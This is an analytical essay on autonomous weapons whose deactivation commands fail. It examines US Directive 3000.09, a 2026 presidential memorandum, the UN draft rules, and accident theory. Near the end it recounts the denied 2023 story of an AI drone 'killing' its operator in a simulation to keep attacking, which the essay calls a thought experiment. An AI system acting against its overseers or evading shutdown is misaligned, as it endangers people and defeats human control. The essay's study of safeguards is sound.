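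Three years later, *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) reported that the team had filled critical gaps in artificial intelligence, autonomy and verification. The 2021 guide contains parts of an answer for fail-safe autonomy, including the individual abort, the separate command pathway and the redundant preset responses. However, it does not put them in order or specify how long an operator should wait for one to work before trying the next.

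If a drone does not turn back when ordered and sends no confirmation within five seconds, such a sequence might begin with a second command over a separate radio. If that also fails, the crew would warn air traffic controllers and request a fighter, while an onboard boundary monitor could still end the flight. The designer would have to keep the steps from interfering with one another. For example, a repeated abort command should not restart the timer that stops the engine.

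The seven-second dive of the loitering munition in the earlier example leaves no time for this. Its designers could require a final confirmation before the dive, so that the munition keeps circling if none arrives. It would then need a safe place to come down when its battery ran low.

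## What policy requires when a weapon fails

The Pentagon's engineering guide can only recommend a second way to stop a weapon, but governments can require one through military policy or a treaty. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, and diplomats in Geneva have spent years working on possible international rules. Neither the directive nor the UN draft of December 2025 contains an explicit rule for when a deactivation command fails.

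To test the wording, suppose an autonomous drone is circling over a town, and its operator has set it to attack military trucks there for the next hour. Refugees then arrive in similar trucks. The operator sends a command to deactivate the drone, but its receiver is broken, so the drone keeps searching.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive binds the department's staff, and mostly uses "will" where the engineering guide uses "should". Its general rule on failure requires designers to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive gives no figure for that level. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, without setting the thresholds.

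For the drone over the town, the important word is "consequences". A manufacturer can reduce the probability of failure by fitting a better receiver, but to reduce the consequences it has to assume the receiver has already failed and limit what the drone can do next. It could, for example, fit a smaller warhead or a battery that lasts 20 minutes instead of an hour.

A weapon that cannot keep to the time, area and other constraints its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A drone with a broken receiver cannot obtain input, so it would have to terminate the engagement. This requirement is a backup because it does not depend on the deactivation command, but it would not protect the refugees, because the drone is inside its area and its hour has not run out. The drone would have to break off only if its constraints covered the presence of civilians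 and its sensors could detect them. Even then, it might still be flying with a live warhead.

The directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A manufacturer could meet this requirement with a well-labelled switch and a good manual, even if the signal did not reach the drone. The control station must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status, so if the return link worked, the operator would at least learn that the drone was still active.

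The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, go further and call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An operator whose commands do not arrive lacks that ability. But the principles do not specify how reliable that ability has to be, or require a second means of deactivation. It is also debatable whether the drone's behaviour is "unintended", because it is looking for trucks, as its operator wanted.

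### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The previous edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had an explicit rule for lost links, which the 2023 edition omits. If communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The definitions preserve much of the 2012 rule. If designers intend a weapon to choose new targets when its link drops, it is not semi-autonomous and normally needs approval from senior officials. But this test depends on the designers' intent, while the 2012 rule was about what the design allowed, so it arguably also covered a weapon that might start choosing targets because of a fault. Neither edition prescribes what a disconnected weapon should do instead, such as return to base or destroy itself.

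| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Standard for senior reviewers | Minimise the probability or consequences of failures | Minimise the probability and consequences of failures |
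| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No separate clause |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those that defend crewed platforms and staffed bases | Also those that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels |

Some of these changes tighten the policy and others loosen it. Under the old standard for reviewers, a manufacturer could argue that an unlikely failure needed no containment. Changing "or" to "and" removes that argument. "Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure" but more realistic, because testing cannot rule out every failure.

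### Testing and senior review

Tests must be realistic and account for adversaries who adapt, and engineers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If a manufacturer changes a weapon after its first operational tests, it must be tested again to check that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". The directive does not list these features, but a deactivation command is surely one of them.

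The directive does not specifically require a test in which the deactivation command fails. Engineers could easily run one on a range by disconnecting an unarmed drone's receiver, sending the command and watching what the drone did. The directive does require testers to show, before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, that programmers can quickly correct any unintended behaviour. Such a correction would protect people from later drones, but not from one already malfunctioning over a town.

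Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify when it runs in automatic mode to defend a base against missiles. Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process.

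This exemption makes sense only if the operator can stop the weapon. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement even if the weapon has failed. Officials could therefore argue that a weapon with a single, unreliable stop command is not operator-supervised and needs the full review. This may be the best basis in the directive for demanding a backup, although the requirement is not explicit.

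The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, but a separate clause still requires legal reviews.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it probably did not cover the Navy's drone boats during their accidents in 2025. A year later, a boat of one of the types involved carried a warhead. Reviewers who looked only at tests of the armed version could miss faults that had already appeared in the unarmed one.

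### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Without the new text, it is impossible to tell whether its rules on failure will be stricter or looser.

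The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that no longer receives commands is not controllable in this sense, so the people drafting the update could use the definition to justify requiring a second means of stopping it. But the memorandum also accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and tells officials to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could be used to argue against such a requirement. Some of the guidance will be in a classified annex.

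A company that supplies a weapon's AI might be able to disable the weapon remotely when the operator cannot, but the memorandum also restricts this backup. Agencies must now make sure that no company can do this without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, because a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon could otherwise disable a weapon in the middle of a war. If the Pentagon wanted a supplier to provide an emergency stop, it would have to arrange this in advance.

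### The cases for speed and caution

The US military's targeting doctrine of April 2026, which the Pentagon has not released, gives reasons both for and against fully autonomous systems. According to NDTV, the doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

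The doctrine expects a shift towards human monitoring, which would make the stop command much more important. Suppose an AI system picks 10,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and the operator notices 90 of the mistakes. If the link breaks, an attack that needs the operator's approval does not happen, but an attack that the operator can only stop goes ahead. The table shows the results when the link fails in 5% of cases and, under heavy jamming, in 50%, assuming that the operator never rejects a correct target.

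| Link failures | Operator's role | Wrong attacks | Legitimate attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Must approve each attack | 9.5 | 495 |
| 5% | Can only stop attacks | 14.5 | 0 |
| 50% | Must approve each attack | 5 | 4,950 |
| 50% | Can only stop attacks | 55 | 0 |

With a good link, requiring approval prevents 5 wrong attacks and 495 legitimate ones. Under heavy jamming, it prevents 50 wrong attacks and almost 5,000 legitimate ones. An army that is losing a war might well consider the loss of so many legitimate attacks unacceptable. However, the operator noticed and tried to stop 45 of the 55 wrong attacks in the last row. A second radio channel would prevent some of them, but the same jamming could block both channels.

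These figures also probably make monitoring look more effective than it is, because they are based on the assumption that operators notice as many mistakes when they only watch as when they must approve each attack. Hawley's experience with Patriot crews suggests that operators would notice fewer when they only watch.

The Pentagon also wants to field counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has issued a memo meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding them. The case for speed is strong, because troops without a working defence are exposed to attack while they wait for approval. But a weapon that shoots down drones can also hit friendly aircraft, and shots that miss can hit people or property on the ground.

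The risk a faster process adds depends on which checks it removes. Repeating a full review of an unchanged gun does little to reduce risk. A review is more useful when the same gun is connected to a new radar or new targeting software, because the connection could introduce faults that neither product had by itself. Problems of this kind reportedly contributed to the drone boat accidents.

EPIC, a US privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That criticism mainly concerns issues other than weapon failures. The lack of a public text is a more direct concern for safeguards, because outside engineers cannot point out a missing backup in rules they have not seen.

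### The draft UN rules

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, says states should ensure that operators can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

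Because of the "and/or", a state could follow this clause with a deactivation command and no backup. The drone over the town would therefore comply. If the command fails 1 time in 20 and a self-destruct timer fails 1 time in 10, a drone with only the command will carry on 1 time in 20. With both safeguards, it will outlast them 1 time in 200, as long as the failures are independent:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

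Even then, the refugees would be in danger until the timer ran out. Unlike the landmine protocol's rules for scattered anti-personnel mines, the draft neither requires a backup nor limits how often safeguards may fail. It also doesn't define "timely".

The "or" is practical, since a timer may be the only safeguard that works on a submerged weapon. A better clause could require both safeguards wherever a radio link is feasible, and an automatic one everywhere else. It would also have to require that the automatic safeguard not create a new danger, such as a drone blowing itself up above a crowded street.

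Other parts of the draft would limit the harm after a failed command. States should restrict the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, and the number, duration and area of those attacks. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A drone that can make one attack in 20 minutes is much less dangerous after a failure than one with six missiles and a day's fuel.

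These measures are recommendations, but the draft also prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law requires. A launch could therefore be unlawful if the commander expects jamming to block the deactivation command and the weapon has no other adequate limit, because he would have difficulty showing that he could limit its effects. The rule is less useful against a hidden fault, such as the broken receiver, because the commander has no reason to expect it.

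States "must" have effective internal ways to investigate and report an incident, but only if it may have involved a violation of humanitarian law. This rule might not require an investigation of a drone that ignored a deactivation command and crashed in an empty field, even though engineers could learn as much from that failure as from a fatal accident.

### Late changes to the text

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. They kept changing the text until the last day, so the adopted wording on deactivation may differ from the December draft. The UN's automatic transcripts, which are not official records, show how difficult the wording had become.

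The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records the chair's reasons for removing a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Anyone who proposes a compulsory backup is likely to face the same problem with wording.

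The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" also changed. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on intention. On the chair's reading, a drone that normally waits for approval but can choose targets by itself if it loses its link would count as autonomous, even if its makers meant that capability only for emergencies.

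### What the main states want

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Under this approach, each state would also decide whether its weapons needed a backup.

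Türkiye also opposed any step towards a binding instrument. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the experts' text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" of a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye might accept an automatic backup more easily than constant supervision, because a timer or boundary limits a weapon without anyone watching it, but it would still object to binding rules.

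Austria wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. It complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It also argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the outstanding issues. The United Kingdom and China took less definite positions in the United Nations transcript, where both welcomed the experts' report and wanted work to continue under the convention. China also supported further developing rules there.

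Support for negotiations had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the review conference in November, nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

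The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Negotiators now have time to include a requirement for both a deactivation command and a backup, but any state that considers the requirement too restrictive can block it.

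### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the ICRC is concerned that the effects of such weapons are difficult to predict and limit.

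A ban on targeting people would remove some of the most dangerous cases, but it would not necessarily cover the drone over the town, because it targets trucks. Patriot was not meant to target people either, but it killed three airmen in 2003.

Whether the ban on unpredictable weapons would apply depends on what "unpredictable" means. If receivers fail on 1% of missions, a commander can predict roughly how many drones in a large fleet will ignore a command, but not which ones. Negotiators could limit the ban to weapons whose normal behaviour is hard to foresee, and then a rare receiver fault would not count. Or they could include weapons whose effects the user can no longer limit after a foreseeable fault. The ban would then probably cover a drone with a single means of deactivation, unless its operating area, flying time and weapons were already tightly limited.

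## The dispute over whether such accidents can be prevented

A ban on unpredictable weapons would be easier to apply if engineers could find every serious fault before a weapon entered service. People who study accidents in hazardous industries disagree about whether that is possible, and the debate on autonomous weapons now includes the same disagreement.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre set out the pessimistic case in 2016. His argument has three premises:

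1. Complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. In war, an enemy will look for such failures and try to cause them.
3. An autonomous weapon that makes a mistake can repeat it until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

He concludes that armed forces should judge such a weapon by how much damage it could do before a person regains control, as well as by how likely it is to fail.

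### Normal accidents

The first premise comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators don't expect. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

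The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but it stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

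Each fault was simple and preventable, but Perrow argues that nobody could have listed every possible combination of them in advance. The stuck relief valve, itself a safety device, made this accident worse.

Anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen if people try it often enough, so calling an accident "inevitable" can mislead. The stronger claim is that nobody can reliably calculate the chance beforehand. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later. A weapons review board with a similar range of estimates could justify either fielding a weapon or scrapping it.

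To support the second premise, Scharre cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main US share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. An automated programme sold shares unusually fast, and other firms' high-speed trading programmes reacted. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market with his own algorithms. Researchers still disagreed about the causes in 2016, but competing programmes clearly made the fall worse. Rival armies would have even less reason than rival traders to tell each other how their software behaves.

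Some of the accidents he calls normal were less surprising than the theory suggests. He counts the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents, but accepts that better design and training could have prevented two of the three failures behind the loss of the Tornado.

### The damage before someone intervenes

Scharre calls the worst case in the third premise the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to correct it.

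He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen or expects to find. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a friendly radar. But it can crash into only one target. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could make the same mistake many times.

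For a simple failure, the number of wrong attacks is

rate of attack × (time to notice + time to stop)

or the amount of ammunition, whichever is smaller. Suppose a drone carries 12 missiles and fires one every 30 seconds, and a fault makes it attack friendly vehicles. Its operator needs two minutes to notice the mistake and one minute to stop the drone. It makes 2 × 3 = 6 wrong attacks. If the link is down, it makes 12. If the operator has to approve each attack, she might approve the first one by mistake, see the result and refuse the rest.

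| Human control | Wrong attacks by one drone | By 20 drones with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack | 1 | 20 |
| Operator can only stop attacks | 6 | 120 |
| No contact with the operator | 12 | 240 |

Human supervision can be useless if a drone fires too quickly. At 10 missiles a minute, the drone would run out after 72 seconds, before the operator had noticed anything wrong. With the original, slower drone, an operator who noticed the mistake after 30 seconds instead of two minutes would cut the number of wrong attacks from six to three.

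These figures do not show that an autonomous weapon does more harm on average. Suppose the drone that needs approval makes one wrong attack in every 1,000 missions, or 10 in 10,000. An autonomous drone that fires all 12 missiles each time it goes wrong would make 24 wrong attacks in 10,000 missions if it went wrong on 1 mission in 5,000, but only six if it went wrong on 1 in 20,000. To be as safe as the drone that needs approval, it would have to go wrong at most one-twelfth as often, and nobody knows whether real autonomous drones would.

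The average also doesn't show how the attacks are spread over time. People tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas drones with the same software may all make the same one. In the example, 20 drones would make 240 wrong attacks in six minutes, which could change the course of a battle, while 240 spread over several years would not.

In a crisis, one attack may be enough to start hostilities. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a commander could send a reusable autonomous drone on patrol before any fighting has begun. If the drone attacked, its software would in effect have started the fighting. Even a weapon that never fires can be a problem if it ignores commands. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, with comparing such a weapon to a minefield, because friendly forces have to keep clear of a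 weapon they can't trust.

### Safeguards that reduce safety

After an expert meeting that included Borrie and Scharre, UNIDIR published its own study, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The study accepts Perrow's theory but is more doubtful than Scharre about human operators. Scharre recommends combining people and machines wherever possible. UNIDIR thinks this would probably not be enough by itself, because accidents with automation often result from how people and machines work together. In such accidents, the machine acts without being told to, its operator only partly understands how it works, and it gives little sign of what it will do next. Holding that operator responsible may only create a scapegoat.

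The study also warns that redundancy can cause accidents, an argument associated with the political scientist Scott Sagan. Adding parts creates more possible interactions and makes the system harder to understand. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applied this argument to nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, when experts were calling for more guards. It identified three ways extra guards could make a site less secure.

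A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, as earlier sections have shown. Each added guard is also another person who might help an attacker.

People may also make less effort when they think someone else is checking. Suppose one officer catches 90% of wrong targets. Two officers who each stay that careful, and whose mistakes are independent, would together miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches just 65%, they miss

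0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12

or 12%, compared with 10% for the single officer.

Finally, a safeguard may encourage people to take more risks. In the first section's example, a second safeguard made a failure to stop about seventeen times less likely. If this reassured commanders enough to use the weapon near civilians twenty times as often, civilians would be in slightly more danger than before.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*, using a computer simulation of a simplified security system. The results supported two of them, including common causes. A simulation can show that extra guards could backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often they do in practice.

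Two of the three mechanisms depend on how people react to a safeguard, so they count more against adding a second human check than against adding a second lock inside a fuze. A soldier who doesn't know about the lock cannot become careless because of it. The argument does not justify removing existing backups. Designers can reduce the problem by giving each person a different task. For example, if one officer checks the target's identity and another checks for civilians nearby, neither can assume the other has done the job.

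### The high-reliability reply

High-reliability theorists think good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Their examples include aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than expected. These organisations train constantly, learn from near misses, and let people on the spot respond to surprises.

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, is probably the best military example. The Navy started it after USS Thresher sank in 1963, and uses it to check each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. By October 2003 it had lost only one more, USS Scorpion in 1968, and SUBSAFE had not certified her. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Luck can't explain such a large difference, although newer submarines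 and changes in how the Navy used them may account for part of it.

Scharre accepts that SUBSAFE greatly reduced the risk but doubts that armed forces could copy it for autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small and unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Many armed forces, some with little interest in safety, could acquire autonomous weapons. The hazards also differ, because the water pressure on a hull depends only on its depth, while an enemy keeps looking for a weapon's weakest point.

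Crews of Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, work on the same ship as the weapon and can quickly switch it from automatic operation back to human control. That ability did not prevent two accidents in which crews misunderstood what they were looking at. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly fighter in 2024.

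UNIDIR reproduces a table in which Sagan compares the two schools. One objection it lists to the high-reliability view is that safety competes with other goals. A commander who needs surprise may order radio silence, even though this prevents the operator from watching or stopping an autonomous weapon. Another is that complex systems need people on the spot to make decisions, while tightly coupled ones need central control because there is no time to improvise. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled therefore needs two incompatible kinds of organisation. According to the table, organisations also learn badly from accidents because they deny responsibility and report them inaccurately. Secrecy can hinder learning too, and the unpublished inquiry into the Lohatla gun accident is a small example.

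The safety record of nuclear weapons can support either school. Nobody has set one off by accident since 1945. But in 1979 a training tape made American officers think a Soviet attack was under way, and in 2007 a bomber flew across the United States with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were aboard. A high-reliability theorist could say that the remaining safeguards worked each time, but Scharre concludes that if armed forces cannot reliably keep track of nuclear weapons, they may do worse with weapons that seem less dangerous.

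SUBSAFE is good evidence that organisations can make accidents much rarer, so the first premise should not discourage anyone from trying to prevent them. It is weaker evidence about a drone that is out of contact, because a submarine's crew can notice a fault and respond to it.

### Review and testing

Weapons-safety specialists also think armed forces can manage the risk, and point to the reviews that armed forces already carry out. Hall, an analyst for the US Joint Staff, explains that the organisation proposing a weapon must first judge whether the benefits justify the risk. Officials then set measurable safety thresholds, and can withdraw their approval or change the programme if the weapon misses one. Safety checks continue for as long as the weapon is in service. Hall concedes that the risk grows as systems become more complex, and that operators find it increasingly hard to predict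 how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts.

These officials do sometimes reject weapons. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gives an example in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). LOCAAS was a munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognised. Work writes that it passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended engagements. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

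The Pentagon's own engineers accept that testing may not reveal everything a complex system can do. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested software contains 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may be harmless.

Both sides use the same incident as evidence. In February 2007, a group of F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the way to their first deployment in the Pacific, and their computers crashed. The pilots got home safely and engineers soon corrected the fault. Scharre argues that this shows testing misses interactions with the environment, even one as easy to anticipate as crossing the date line. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) sees such failures as part of how engineers make systems safer. He warns that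 if every fault leads to calls to cancel a project, developers will hide faults.

Wood was responding to widespread press reports from that June that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because he kept it from attacking its targets. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story said it was a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

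Wood is right that punishing honest reports makes weapons less safe. But learning from failures works best when the first failure does little harm, as with the F-22s. If an autonomous weapon's first serious fault appears in combat, people may die before engineers learn about it. Reviews are also less suited to the dangers that concerned Perrow, which are those nobody has thought of. An armed force can accept both arguments by using reviews to make failures rarer and limiting the damage from those that still occur.

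### The cost of refusing autonomy

Work argues that rejecting autonomy can also kill people. In the Second World War, half the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Guided weapons now usually land within tens of feet, so armed forces need fewer bombs and smaller warheads. He also notes that people, not machines, made most of the misidentifications behind civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He attributes the loss of the Iranian airliner to overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented it.

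He opposes any rule that a human must always be able to stop a weapon. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. If a rule made such weapons impractical, commanders might use unguided ones that harm more civilians.

This is a good argument against requiring supervision at every step, but a weaker one for letting machines choose targets freely. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from weapons that steer themselves towards a target a person has chosen. The Pentagon also classes the bomb with 40 munitions as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the group of vehicles. Work's claim that AI will reduce misidentification is a forecast that depends on how well the AI performs outside its tests.

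The argument for letting weapons fire without individual approval is strongest for defence against missiles. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute and an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only six, and the other 14 get past. Scharre accepts this, and notes that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire without individual approval. He is less convinced by the case for offensive weapons that choose their targets while out of contact, since a person in a nearby aircraft might still be able to approve attacks over a short-range link.

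### What each form of containment cannot do

The table shows several forms of containment applied to the drone with 12 missiles. Except where noted, the drone has no contact with its operator.

| Form of containment | Most wrong attacks | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Carry 4 missiles instead of 12 | 4 per drone | Prevent the first four |
| Switch the weapons off after 4 minutes | 8 per drone | Help if the drone fires all its missiles sooner |
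| Confine the drone to a small area | 12 per drone | Protect friendly forces or civilians inside the area |
| Send 5 drones instead of 20 | 60 in total, not 240 | Reduce the harm that each drone can do |
| Pause after 2 attacks until an operator confirms | 2 per drone | Distinguish a wrong attack from a correct one |
| Have an operator who watches and can stop attacks | 6 per drone | Work without a link, or if the operator doesn't notice the mistake |

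The first four are fixed limits, which are useful because they work even if nobody recognises that something has gone wrong. They also restrict the weapon when it is working properly, so a drone with four missiles cannot stop a column of 12 tanks. The limit on ammunition is the hardest to defeat, because a software fault cannot load more missiles. But it applies only to a single flight, so if the ground crew rearm the drone without finding the fault, it can make four more wrong attacks.

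After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic halts in trading when prices fall too quickly. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* proposed pausing weapons in a similar way, with "human circuit breakers". An exchange can measure a falling price immediately, but no similar number reveals an attack on the wrong target. A weapon's circuit breaker therefore has to use a cruder measure, such as the number or speed of its attacks, and could trip in the middle of a genuine battle. Circuit breakers on US exchanges tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

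A trading halt also applies to everyone in the market. In war, as Scharre points out, no outside authority can halt both sides. An enemy may therefore attack an army that has paused its weapons.

A human outside the system can use knowledge that the machine lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. In the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, a computer blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a human operator then confirms each target.

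But people can also make things worse when they take over. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation and stalled it, killing all 228 people aboard. An outsider also needs a working way to stop the weapon. Someone standing next to a gun can cut its power, but a software "kill switch" depends on the communications link and on the weapon carrying out the command, as Defense One notes.

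Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon may do when it loses its link, and Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, so it might fire on a friendly aircraft that it mistakes for an attacker. A "fail-deadly" one may choose new targets, which exposes people to the full 12 attacks in the example. Even a fail-safe weapon could harm civilians who have moved close to an approved target since the link failed.

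None of these measures reliably prevents the first wrong attack. Only keeping a weapon out of service does that, and Scharre thinks the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be very great to justify the risk. One option UNIDIR put to governments was a ban or moratorium that would require anyone who wanted to introduce such weapons to show first that they were safe. UNIDIR thought the prospects for this were poor.
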